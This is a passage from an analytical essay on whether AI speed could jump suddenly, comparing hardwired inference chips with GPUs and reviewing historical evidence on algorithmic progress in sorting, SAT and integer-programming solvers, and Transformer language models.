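| 1 | 16.2 | 296 | 296 |
| 16 | 19.2 | 4,000 | 250 |
| 200 | 56 | 17,100 | 86 |

With 200 users, the H200's ceiling on total output is about the same as the speed the HC1 gives one user. A real GPU would fall short of that ceiling, and the HC1 may also be able to serve several users at once, since different parts of the circuit could work on different users' tokens. But Taalas's product page lists only the speed per user, so the chips' total output can't be compared. According to heise online, Taalas promises a twentieth of the cost of ordinary GPUs and a tenth of the power. Even the cost reduction Taalas claims is much smaller than the speedup it claims.

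Measurements on a newer GPU show that longer conversations make batching less effective. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, ran Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion weights, on an Nvidia B300 with about 16,000 tokens of conversation per user. Going from one user to sixteen raised total output 5.3-fold, from 445 to 2,346 tokens per second, and cut the energy per token by almost two thirds, but each user waited three times as long for a token. Each extra user added about 0.28 milliseconds to every round, mostly for reading that user's cache.

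Overhead, as well as bandwidth, limited the B300's speed. Manohararajah and Thangarasa attribute more than a millisecond of every round to software and to starting and scheduling programs on the GPU. With a small model, this overhead can take longer than reading the weights. Better software could remove some of it without new hardware, and they estimate that a carefully tuned system would roughly halve their own chip's lead over the GPU.

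### The Hardwired-Neurons processor

The largest claimed gain comes from a chip that nobody has built. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, designed a processor for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion weights. They laid out its main circuits and simulated the full system of 16 chips. The simulated system produced 249,960 tokens per second, 5,555 times the 45 tokens per second of an Nvidia H100, the H200's predecessor.

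The main problem for Liu and colleagues was cost. A factory needs a separate set of masks for each different chip, and a straightforward design would have spread the model over more than 200 chips, each with its own weights and therefore its own masks. They estimated that these masks would cost 6 billion dollars. To avoid this cost, they stored the weights in the pattern of the metal wires above the transistors.

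The method works because a 4-bit weight can have only 16 values. An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If three inputs have the weight 5, the chip can compute 5 × (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃) with one multiplication instead of three. Each neuron therefore has 16 regions, one for each possible weight, and a wire carries each input to the region for its weight. Each region adds up its inputs and multiplies the sum once by that weight, so a neuron with 2,880 inputs needs 16 multiplications instead of 2,880.

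Only the upper wires differ between chips, so all 16 can share 60 of their 70 mask layers, including the most expensive ones. This cuts the cost of the masks to about $65 million. Including design, manufacturing and testing, the first version would cost $184 million, and each later set of weights would cost $44.3 million. For a model with 8 billion weights, the first version would cost $38 million.

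The factor of 5,555 greatly overstates what the design adds, because it compares 16 chips with one GPU. Per square millimetre of silicon, the factor is about 340. The simulated processor also reaches its full output only when it handles 216 conversations at once, so each user gets about 1,160 tokens per second, or 26 times the H100's 45.

The H100's speed of 45 tokens per second is suspiciously low. Liu and colleagues say they tuned each system for its best throughput, but they don't say how many users the GPU served. The model uses only about 5 billion of its weights for each token. Even if each weight took a full byte, twice what most of them need, the H100's bandwidth of 3,350 GB per second would allow up to 670 tokens per second for one user. If a well-tuned H100 came close to that, the new processor would be less than twice as fast for a single user.

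Their cost comparison has the same weakness. They compare eight of the new systems, with a combined output of about 2 million tokens per second, with 10,000 H100s. They credit the new systems with 4.44 times the cluster's output, which implies 45 tokens per second per GPU. They conclude that the hardwired systems, with new weights every year, produce 8.57 times as many tokens per dollar over three years. That advantage would disappear if each H100 produced 386 tokens per second across all its users, which is well below its ceiling for a single user.

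However, the comparison assigns the whole design cost to a single rack of machines, and most of that cost would not recur for additional racks. A company with enough demand could spread the cost over many more tokens, so the design might beat GPUs on cost even against a fair baseline.

### A fixed architecture with replaceable weights

Manohararajah and Thangarasa propose a compromise. Their company, Exstill, has designed a chip that fixes the model's architecture, meaning the number of layers and the sequence of calculations, but loads the weights into on-chip memory. The owner could train new weights for a new task without making a new chip. Like the Hardwired-Neurons processor, the chip exists only as a design.

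They compare the design's energy use with the minimum the arithmetic alone could take. In a detailed simulation of the circuit, one multiplication and its addition used 246 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule). At 16,000 tokens of conversation, Qwen3-1.7B needs 3.6 billion of these operations per token, or 0.89 millijoules. The B300 used 994 millijoules per token when serving one user, more than 1,100 times as much. A chip designed for the unchanged model would use 3.4 times the minimum, or about 3 millijoules, but would have room for only one conversation of that length.

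They then redesigned the model along with the chip while holding the model's quality constant. This cut the arithmetic by two thirds and left room for twelve conversations. The chip's projected energy use fell to 0.52 millijoules per token, and each of the twelve users would get 19,921 tokens per second. That is 110 times as fast as a B300 serving twelve users, with 690 times less energy per token. Redesigning the model thus cut energy use by a further factor of almost six. But the model and chip were designed to fit each other, so running the new model on an ordinary GPU probably wouldn't bring the same gain.

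The table compares the speed for one user. The models differ, so only the first three rows allow a direct comparison.

| Processor | Model | Where the weights are | Tokens per second | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | separate memory chips | about 230 | in use |
| Cerebras | Llama 3.1 8B | on-chip memory | 1,936 | in use |
| Taalas HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B | the circuit | about 17,000 | demonstration chip |
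| Hardwired-Neurons | gpt-oss-120b | the wiring | about 1,160, with 216 users | simulated |
| Exstill | redesigned model, 1.7 billion weights | on-chip memory | 19,921, with 12 users | simulated |

The fastest designs all run small models. Exstill's larger version, for a model with 4 billion weights, serves only four users, at 13,998 tokens per second each. The HC1 holds 8 billion weights on a chip that is about as large as a factory can make in one piece. At that density, a model with a trillion weights would need 125 chips, which would have to pass data to one another for every token. Exstill's chip is meant to work alongside GPUs, not replace them for large models. It would do smaller jobs, such as checking prompts for safety or guessing tokens for speculative decoding. In Exstill's simulations, guessing tokens this way made large open models up to 6.6 times as fast for a single user.

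### AMD buys Taalas

AMD (2026), Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, announced on 6 August that it had agreed to buy Taalas. It plans to combine Taalas's technology with its Instinct GPUs in complete systems. AMD did not disclose the price at the time, but it completed the purchase on 17 November for about 2.9 billion dollars, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMD Stock Dips Overnight After Nvidia-Triggered Rally*, which drew on an AMD filing. Kosmo's *Drei Ingenieure aus Ex-Jugoslawien* notes that up to 1.4 billion dollars of this depends on conditions that AMD has not published.

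The price is high for a company that, according to heise online, developed its first chip with 24 people and 30 million dollars. This suggests that AMD takes the approach seriously, although almost half of the money is conditional. But AMD does not seem to expect such chips to replace GPUs. According to *AMD macht ernst*, an article on the financial site finanzen.net, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July that GPUs would continue to make up most of the market because they are flexible.

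Taalas has yet to show publicly that the approach works for larger models. When it announced the HC1, it expected to have a medium-sized reasoning model running on the same platform in its laboratory by spring 2026 and to offer it to customers soon afterwards. It planned to put a leading model on its second-generation chip, the HC2, in the winter. IT Masters Mag's *AMD adquiere Taalas para reforzar sus chips de inferencia AI* reported in August that the company was still developing chips for larger models. Reports of the completed sale to AMD in November mention only the HC1 by name, so neither the larger model nor the HC2 appears to have shipped. AMD has not said which of its products will use the technology or when they will go on sale, according to iXBT's *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas*.

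### Two months to freeze a model

A new model needs a new chip, but Taalas says it can make the change quickly. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reported that only two of the chip's more than 100 layers differ from one model to the next, and that the company gives its "tape-out time" as about two months. Tape-out is when a finished design goes to the factory, so the two months might not include manufacturing. BetaKit's *US chip giant AMD to acquire Taalas* (2026) described the claim more broadly, as launching a new chip in two months. A factory could save time by preparing wafers in advance and adding the last layers when the weights are ready, as Liu and colleagues propose for their own design.

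Even on the faster reading, the conversion takes two months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that a model stayed in the lead for a median of about seven weeks. If Taalas began converting a leading model on the day of its release, another model would usually have overtaken it before the chip was ready. The model's developer could start the conversion as soon as the weights were final, but it would then have to hold back the finished model or release it on GPUs first.

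Frequent updates would also be expensive. Liu and colleagues assume new weights once a year, which means two updates in three years. Replacing the weights every seven weeks would take about 21 updates and cost 930 million dollars. On their figures, which include a very slow H100, the advantage in output per dollar would drop from 8.57 times to about 2 times. Seven weeks is an extreme case, because the lead often passes between companies and a single developer replaces its own model less often.

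A model can remain useful long after better ones are released. Llama 3.1 was more than a year and a half old when Taalas announced the HC1. Companies that sort documents or screen prompts may prefer an older model that answers almost instantly and costs less. A chip with a built-in model gives them existing capabilities faster and at lower cost, while the most capable models continue to run on GPUs.

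The calculation would change if new models came out less often, or if one model were good enough that customers wanted to keep it for years. Taalas took about two and a half years to develop its first chip, but a company that already had the tools could build a popular model into a chip within months. The model's users might see a tenfold increase in speed over the best hardware previously available to them. People who expect sudden jumps can reasonably count this as a potential speedup that hasn't been used yet, though Taalas has so far demonstrated it only for a small model.

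## How often algorithms have improved by large steps

A dedicated chip does the same calculation with less waste, so the most it can save is what was being wasted. A better algorithm needs less calculation to reach the same answer, and the saving often grows with the size of the problem.

A program can sort a list of *n* items by comparing every item with every other, which takes about *n*² steps. Merge sort instead splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way, and merges the two sorted halves in a single pass. About log₂ *n* rounds of halving leave only single items, and merging takes about *n* steps for each round, so the total is about *n* log₂ *n* steps. For 1,000 items, that is about 10,000 steps instead of a million, or 100 times fewer. Merge sort takes about 50,000 times fewer steps for a million items and about 33 million times fewer for a billion.

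A gain is scale-dependent if its size changes with the size of the problem. On a list of 1,000 items, merge sort gives the same speedup as a chip that compares numbers 100 times as fast. On a list of a million items, merge sort's speedup is 500 times the chip's. A company that had only ever sorted short lists might see little reason to switch to merge sort. With its first long list, switching would make sorting 50,000 times as fast, even though nobody had discovered anything new.

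The largest steps come on problems where computing time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. *How quickly do algorithms improve?* (Gordon, 2021) compares these problems to guessing the combination of a lock. A lock with four dials of ten digits each has 10,000 combinations, but a lock with fifty dials has 10⁵⁰, too many for any computer to try. If someone found a way to test each dial separately, 500 tries would be enough. An algorithm that reduces exponential growth to polynomial growth (*n*², *n*³ and so on) can therefore solve problems that no faster chip could.

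### Improvements to 113 textbook problems

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) is the broadest count of large improvements in algorithms, drawing on 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers. It groups algorithms into 113 families, each of which solves one problem, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest path through a network. It counts a new algorithm as an improvement only if the number of operations needed in the worst case grows more slowly with the size of the problem than it did for earlier algorithms.

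An algorithm family contains eight algorithms on average, but only 1.44 improvements after the first algorithm. That makes 163 improvements across all 113 families since 1940, or about two a year. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34 percent of the families known by then, and the share fell in later decades. Even at the 1970s pace, a given family would improve in only about one decade out of three. A family whose best algorithm took *n*³ steps had a 1.55 percent chance of moving to *n*² in any given year, which implies an average wait of about 65 years. The yearly chance of moving from *n*² to *n* was 0.5 percent, which implies an average wait of 200 years.

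Sometimes several improvements came close together. In 1977, Ulf Grenander posed the problem of finding which run of consecutive numbers in a list has the largest sum. His first solution took *n*³ steps. Within two years, he had found one that took *n*² and Michael Shamos had found one that took *n* log *n*. In 1982, Jay Kadane found one that took only *n*. For a list of a million numbers, these improvements cut the number of steps by factors of about 1,000,000, 50,000 and 20, or a trillion altogether. Progress then stopped, because any algorithm has to read all *n* numbers. The argument for a sudden jump depends on clusters like this one, which came while the problem was new.

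The next table compares the families' average yearly improvement with that of hardware, which Sherry and Thompson measured with a standard test of processor speed.

| Size of the problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Just under half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, even for large problems, in some cases because the first algorithm was already the best possible. Another 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year, far faster than hardware has improved under Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. These were mainly families whose running time went from growing exponentially with problem size to growing polynomially.

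Average yearly rates make progress look smoother than it was. Suppose a family of algorithms improved only once in fifty years, from *n*² to *n* log *n*. For a problem of size one billion, its average rate of improvement would be 41 percent a year, although it did not improve in 49 of those years. Sherry and Thompson describe algorithmic improvements as "large, but infrequent", in contrast to the steady gains from hardware.

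Sherry and Thompson's method ignores constant multipliers, which can cancel a theoretical gain. The theoretically fastest ways of multiplying large matrices, the main operation in neural networks, have such large constants that, as far as they know, nobody has ever used them. This seems to be an exception, because in the 65 percent of algorithm families where they could count the actual steps for the first and last algorithm, the improvements were nearly the same with the constants included.

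The count also leaves out algorithms that give approximate answers. According to *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026), these can bring gains many orders of magnitude larger. Neural networks are approximate too, so the count is only indirect evidence about them. The computation needed to train a network already grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples, so an improvement from *n*² to *n* log *n* isn't available there.

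Memory use has improved less than speed. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (2025) calculated the memory needs of more than 800 algorithms for the same set of problems. *The Impact of Approximation* reports that memory use has improved only minimally for 80 percent of problems. This matters for language models because bandwidth limits how fast they can run.

### Six fields up to 2013

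A theoretical improvement may go unused for years, so progress in the programs people actually ran also matters. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) found that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware, and mostly smooth on the scale of years. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeated her estimate "with low confidence".

Grace's first field was Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Engineers use SAT solvers for tasks such as checking chip designs. She compared the best times on 189 practical and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive contests between 2007 and 2011. The time needed fell by 19 percent a year on average, 13 percent in the first two years and 36 percent in the next two. Her summary gives a lower range for SAT as a whole, 5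 to 15 percent a year. Some problems took almost as long as before, while others took a tiny fraction of the time. Times improved by 24 percent a year on problems that had taken more than 100 seconds, and by 9 percent on those that had taken less than a second.

Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, with roughly half of the gain coming from hardware. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64 percent, counting a draw as half a win. Progress was smooth from the 1960s until the last few years of the record. On comparable hardware, the best program of 2013 was 256 points stronger than the best of 2006, and nearly all of that gain seems to have come in one jump in 2008, with a new version of a program called Rybka. The jump equals about five years of progress at the usual rate, or about ten years of software progress if only half of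 that rate came from software. Ten years is the lower threshold for a discontinuity, but the estimate of one half is very uncertain. After the jump, the top ratings hardly moved for several years.

One Swedish chess rating list showed an even larger jump in 2008, because its maintainers added the new Rybka and switched to faster computers at the same time. The faster computers alone raised the average program by 120 points. The maintainers had kept testing on an old computer until then, so the hardware gains appeared on the list all at once, together with Rybka's. A rarely updated record can therefore make steady progress look sudden.

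Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is a unit of handicap, equal to one extra move for the weaker player at the start. Progress varied from year to year. In a yearly challenge against strong young players, the handicap a program needed to win fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year, but at another point it did not change for three years. Grace's data end in 2013, three years before DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

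Factoring means splitting a large number into primes. The record rose from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits, a gain of 5.5 digits a year. But the teams that set the later records used about 10,000 times as much computing as those of 1990, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better algorithms.

For physics simulations, Grace relied on a report that argued for more public funding of such simulations, so its examples may be unusually impressive. In simulations of magnetic fusion, hardware and software contributed about equally. Between 1970 and 1995, faster computers sped up simulations of magnetic materials by a factor of 1,000, and better algorithms sped them up by a factor of 10 million.

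Integer programming means finding the best values for many quantities under constraints, where some of the quantities must be whole numbers. Assigning airline crews to flights is one example. The programs that solve these problems roughly doubled in speed each year, the fastest progress measured in any of the six fields.

In machine learning, accuracy gains diminished steeply on most tasks. Programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences reached 60 to 77 percent accuracy in 1989, 90 percent in 1992 and only 93 percent in 2008, though the tests differed. Image recognition was an exception. In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton's team cut the error rate in the ImageNet contest to about 15 percent, when other teams were at about 25 percent. In an email that Grace quotes, the AI researcher Yann LeCun said the team had used a well-known kind of neural network with extremely efficient GPU code,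 which let them train a model in about a week on one machine. The team spent eight months trying improvements.

The ImageNet result fits the argument for a sudden jump better than anything else in Grace's survey. A known algorithm, fast code and a suitable chip together produced a result that surprised the field. The large dataset also helped, so speed was not the only cause. Neural networks later became more efficient to train, but in several steps over seven years.

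### Solvers over two decades

Algorithmic progress is unusually easy to isolate in commercial integer-programming solvers, because people can run old and new versions on the same computer. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) extended Grace's analysis and found that speed on 1,892 problems had doubled every 13 months for 21 years, a total speedup of about 680,000 times, compared with about 1,500 times from Moore's law. They note that the head of a solver company designed the test, and that the trend is smooth partly because it averages over many problems.

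This smooth trend contains one large step. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes how the solver CPLEX became almost ten times faster between two versions in the late 1990s. Its developers had added several kinds of cutting planes, which are extra constraints that exclude fractional answers without excluding any whole-number answer. Ralph Gomory had published one kind in 1958, but commercial solvers left such known mathematics largely unused for some forty years. The new version used up this slack, and a chart of the solver's history labels the step "Mining Theoretical Backlog". At a doubling every 13 months, though, a factor of ten equals only about three and a half years of progress.

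Later progress looks much slower. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared the best solvers from around 2001 and from 2020 on the same modern computer. On problems that both generations could solve within a day, the new solvers were about 50 times as fast for integer programming, a gain of 22 percent a year. For linear programming, where no quantity has to be a whole number, they were about 9 times as fast. Old software ran about 20 times as fast on a new computer as on an old one. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms therefore contributed about 1.3 times as much as hardware in integer programming and 0.7 times as much in linear programming, close to Grace's range.

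Speedups on individual problems varied widely around the averages. One problem took two seconds with both the old and new solvers. Another took the old solver more than 32 hours on an old computer, but the new solver took under 3 seconds on a new one, a speedup of about 44,000 times. The old solver had searched 28,354 branches of possibilities, while the new one found the answer without branching.

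The average of 50 leaves out the largest gains because it covers only problems that the old solvers could finish. In a newer collection of 240 problems, there were 149 that no old solver could finish in a full day, even on the modern computer. The new solvers typically needed 104 seconds. According to Koch and colleagues, when a problem first becomes solvable, the reason is nearly always a better algorithm. Algorithms and hardware then typically both speed up the solution until the problem counts as easy, and after that only hardware helps. A field can therefore improve smoothly while its individual problems become solvable one after another, each in a large jump.

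The two sides can reasonably disagree about whether AI progress should look like the average across many problems or like progress on a single problem. People who expect steady progress can point out that useful AI systems do many different tasks. Their opponents can reply that nearly all of those tasks now depend on the same few calculations, so one better algorithm could affect them all at once.

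Optimization solvers have improved through many small contributions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the combined gain from hardware and algorithms since the early 2000s at between three and six orders of magnitude, and finds no single technique that explains it. Koch and colleagues observed that each new idea helps a smaller share of problems than the last. They knew of no leading solver that used GPUs in 2020, but developers have since begun to use them for linear programming, so some room for improvement remained.

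Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) directly compared algorithms and hardware in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. They got a computer from 1999 running again and took another from 2019, then tested solvers from both eras on each machine. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

| Solvers | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Three from 1996 to 2003 | 73 by the best one, 87 by at least one | 93 by the best one, 124 by at least one |
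| Three from 2016 to 2019 | 106 by the best one, 124 by at least one | 195 by the best one, 198 by at least one |

Over twenty years, better algorithms thus helped about as much as better hardware, and slightly more if one compares the best single solvers. The result comes from one set of problems, which Fichte and colleagues chose to be neither too hard for the old solvers nor too easy for the new ones.

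They also tested solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style to represent different periods. On the 2019 computer, his version of the method that dominated in the early 1990s solved 4 problems, or 45 if another program simplified them first. His version of the method that replaced it solved 98, or 104 with simplification. When the newer method reaches a contradiction, it identifies which choices caused it and adds a rule against repeating them. This was a large improvement, even on problems that nobody had chosen to demonstrate it.

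### How the choice of problems changes the rate

The same step looks far larger on problems that someone picked afterwards. João Marques-Silva, who helped develop the newer method, collected examples to show how fast SAT solvers had improved. One formula took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a speedup of about 16,000 times. It is unclear which computers he used, but hardware could explain only a small part of the speedup. In the contests that Grace analysed, organizers chose the problems before anyone knew how much solvers would improve on them, and the typical gain over two years was a factor of about 1.5. Even Marques-Silva's list included a formula that no solver could finish within the time limit in any year.

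Public claims often rely on selected cases. A White House advisory report in 2010 cited a production-planning task that could be solved 43 million times faster than 15 years earlier. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. Grace thought the example was very likely chosen because its speedup was large. The report concluded that algorithms had outpaced hardware "in many areas", but Sherry and Thompson point out that its evidence came from a single kind of problem.

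Contest figures can also understate progress. Grace could not include problems that no solver had finished in the earlier contest, so her averages leave out progress from unsolvable to solvable. They also give too much weight to problems that someone happened to solve unusually fast in the first year, which makes later progress look smaller.

Even for a fixed set of problems, the method of measurement can change the result a thousandfold. Grace's record of the CPLEX solver runs from the 1991 version to the 2007 version, and a doubling every year over that period would make the solver about 65,000 times faster. Koch and colleagues cite a direct comparison of the same two versions, on almost the same problems, that found an average speedup of 68 times. The time limit probably explains the difference. The 1991 version solved only 15 percent of the problems within 30,000 seconds, and a direct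 comparison treats each unsolved problem as if it had taken just over 30,000 seconds. Comparing each version with the next and multiplying the results avoids much of this understatement.

Researchers can also inflate a speedup by choosing a longer time limit. Koch and colleagues showed this on the newer collection, where the new solvers were 37 times as fast as the old ones with a one-hour limit and 335 times as fast with a 24-hour limit. Counting every failure as 100 times the 24-hour limit raised the factor to 8,125.

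Marques-Silva's examples prove that algorithms sometimes improve more than a thousandfold in a single step. Estimating how likely such a step is for a particular problem that matters to AI requires looking at problems chosen in advance. On those problems, large steps are uncommon, and typical gains are between about 10 and 40 percent a year.

### Why hardware and algorithms improve at similar rates

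Shortly before Grace's report appeared, Robin Hanson quoted from a draft of it on his blog, Overcoming Bias, and asked why algorithms had improved about as fast as hardware. He found this odd because a few huge companies make hardware, while many small groups of specialists develop algorithms and copy from one another.

He considered four explanations. Both technologies are digital, which makes it easier to reason about them formally, but many other digital technologies have improved more slowly. Both fields use software tools, but experts do not usually give those tools much credit. Better algorithms might make each new generation of hardware possible, but that did not match what he had heard. He found it most plausible that researchers always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms and need faster computers to try them out. He later added that researchers may already know algorithms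 that are useful only on larger machines.

The merge sort example shows how this could work. Faster computers let people take on larger problems, where an algorithm with a lower growth rate saves more computation, even if it has more overhead at the start. Sherry and Thompson's results fit this, since the share of algorithm families that improved faster than hardware rises from 18 to 43 percent as the problem size grows from a thousand to a billion. The time leap experiment also offers some support. The solver that solved the most problems on the 2019 computer did worst of the three new solvers on the 1999 one, possibly because its developers had tuned it for modern hardware.

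Hanson's preferred explanation led him to a prediction. Chips had almost stopped getting faster at doing one step after another but were still improving at doing many steps at once, so he expected sequential algorithms to improve more slowly from then on and parallel ones to keep their pace. The evidence since then is mixed. Integer-programming solvers depend heavily on sequential work, and Koch and colleagues reported that they kept improving with every release even though hardware gains had "gone mostly stale". But 22 percent a year is well below the earlier rates, as Hanson would have expected. In Sherry and Thompson's data, improvements had already become rarer after the 1970s, when sequential speed was still rising quickly.

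The similarity between the rates of algorithmic and hardware progress may be weaker than it looked in 2013. Hanson's examples came mostly from fields known for fast progress, and in the broader sample most algorithms improved more slowly than hardware. The comparison also depends on which hardware is used. Moore's law gives a factor of about 1,500 over 21 years, while *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) uses an estimate of about 570,000 for hardware between 1993 and 2015. Solvers that improved by a factor of several hundred thousand were far ahead of hardware by the first figure and about level with it by the second.

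If Hanson's explanation is even partly right, a large gain in hardware would tend to bring gains in algorithms soon afterwards, as researchers test old ideas that had needed too much computing power. GPUs made this possible for neural networks before the ImageNet contest of 2012. Speedups would then be more likely to arrive close together. But algorithms would also be unable to improve much faster than hardware, and Hanson concluded that AI systems that improve their own algorithms are less likely to make huge gains that way.

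## Efficiency gains in language models

A formula gives the speedup from merge sort, but there is no such formula for neural networks, so researchers measure how much compute an old and a new training method need to reach the same result. If the gains came in many small steps, progress would be smooth, because a few more or fewer steps in one year make little difference. If most of the gain came from a few large steps, another could arrive at any time.

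*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote that AI companies often find efficiency improvements of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times and once in a while 10 times. About 13 improvements of 1.2 times multiply together to equal one tenfold improvement. Rare large improvements could therefore produce most of the progress even if nearly every improvement is small.

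### Two early estimates

Hernandez and Brown retrained published image classifiers and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, an efficiency gain of 72 percent a year.

For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, inferred the gain from published results. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and recorded each one's publication date, number of weights *N*, number of training tokens *D*, and loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. They started from a known scaling law:

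loss = *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

They then assumed that weights and training tokens become more effective every year. They multiplied *N* and *D* by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date, and chose the growth rates that best fitted the data. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so adding the two growth rates gives the growth rate of effective compute. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, falling by a factor of about 22,000 over the whole period.

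The halving time is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over ten years, the shorter time would multiply efficiency by about 100 million, and the longer one by about 340.

The method also cannot distinguish small steps from large ones, because it assumes smooth growth. Ho and colleagues tried versions in which the exponents α and β differed between kinds of model or changed over time, so that the gain would depend on the model's size. These versions predicted the data almost as well. Anson Ho later wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that his model also wrongly assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. One critic calculated that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower.

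### Transformers against LSTMs

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained old and new kinds of model themselves for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The Transformer, which replaced it and underlies today's language models, relates each token directly to the earlier ones.

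They trained a series of LSTMs, a series of modern Transformers, and a series of "retro" Transformers without four improvements made after 2017. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million weights and learned from the same collection of web text. No model can predict text perfectly, so the loss has a floor, which they estimated at 1.9. Above the floor, the loss fell as a power of the training compute *C*:

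loss − 1.9 = *A* × *C*^(−α)

The fitted exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Halving the loss above the floor therefore takes about 1,700 times as much compute for the modern Transformer (2^(1/0.093)) and about 31,000 times as much for the LSTM (2^(1/0.067)).

The exponents also show how the Transformer's advantage grows. If a Transformer trained with compute *C*ₜ and an LSTM trained with *C*ₗ reach the same loss, then *C*ₗ^0.067 is proportional to *C*ₜ^0.093. It follows that *C*ₗ is proportional to *C*ₜ^(0.093/0.067), or *C*ₜ^1.388. Dividing by *C*ₜ gives the advantage:

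*C*ₗ / *C*ₜ ∝ *C*ₜ^0.388

Each tenfold rise in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by 10^0.388, or about 2.4. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach a loss 2.5 above it.

This gain depends on scale, as merge sort's does. The improvements to Transformers after 2017 instead lowered the compute needed by a roughly constant factor and hardly changed the exponent.

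### Two changes and a factor of 3,360

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, which they took as typical for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they reconstructed a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold since the LSTM, or 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023.

| Change | Gain at the 2023 scale | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
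| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6 | 12% |

Two changes thus account for 88 percent of the logarithmic gain, and both are scale-dependent. The second corrected a rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Given ten times the compute, a developer following this rule would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, a team at DeepMind showed with a model called Chinchilla that model size and data should grow about equally, by a factor of 3.2 each.

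In the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derived, the correction brings almost no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, a gain of 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 times at 10²⁴. (They assume that developers had followed the old rule, which is unclear for many models.) Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the mistake lasted two years because it made little difference until training runs became very large, and because finding it took many expensive runs. The potential gain from correcting the rule grew with compute, but developers corrected it fairly early, when the gain was 2 to 4 times at the largest scales by Ho and colleagues' estimate.

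The remaining changes were small. Gundlach and colleagues found gains of 1.17 times from a newer activation function (the non-linear step inside each layer), 1.44 times from a better way of encoding word order, and 1.87 times from rescaling numbers at a different point in each layer. Combining several such changes gave less than the product of their separate gains. The factor of 2.6 also includes a factor of 2, taken from other studies, for mixture-of-experts models.

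Josephson and his colleagues found a similar pattern in a model with 165 million weights. Three widely used improvements together increased efficiency by a factor of about 3.5, compared with 10 to 50 for the Transformer at large scale. One of the three, FlashAttention, saves time without reducing the number of operations, so together they probably reduced arithmetic by a factor of less than 3.5.

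Most of the measured gain in large language models therefore came from a few large changes. This supports the premise that single changes can give large speedups, but the gain from the Transformer did not arrive all at once. Gundlach and colleagues put its advantage at 2017 compute levels at about 77 times. That equals about six years of algorithmic progress at 2.1 times a year. Training compute was also growing by about 4.1 times a year, and at the combined rate of 8.6 times a year, the 77-fold advantage equals only about two years of progress. The rest of the advantage came as developers trained larger Transformers, so it grew at the pace of their budgets.

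People who expect sudden jumps can instead argue that a new architecture with a better exponent could give a much larger gain on its first full-scale use than the Transformer did in 2017, because developers now train models with far more compute. If the new architecture matched the Transformer at 10¹⁹ FLOPs and improved on its exponent by the same ratio as the Transformer improved on the LSTM's, it would be about 210 times as efficient as the Transformer at 10²⁵ FLOPs. That is nearly three times the advantage the Transformer had in 2017. Nobody has shown that such an architecture exists.

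### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The final experiments behind the factor of 3,360 took three days on eight GPUs. The largest runs used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOPs, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, and small errors in the exponents would change the factor a great deal.

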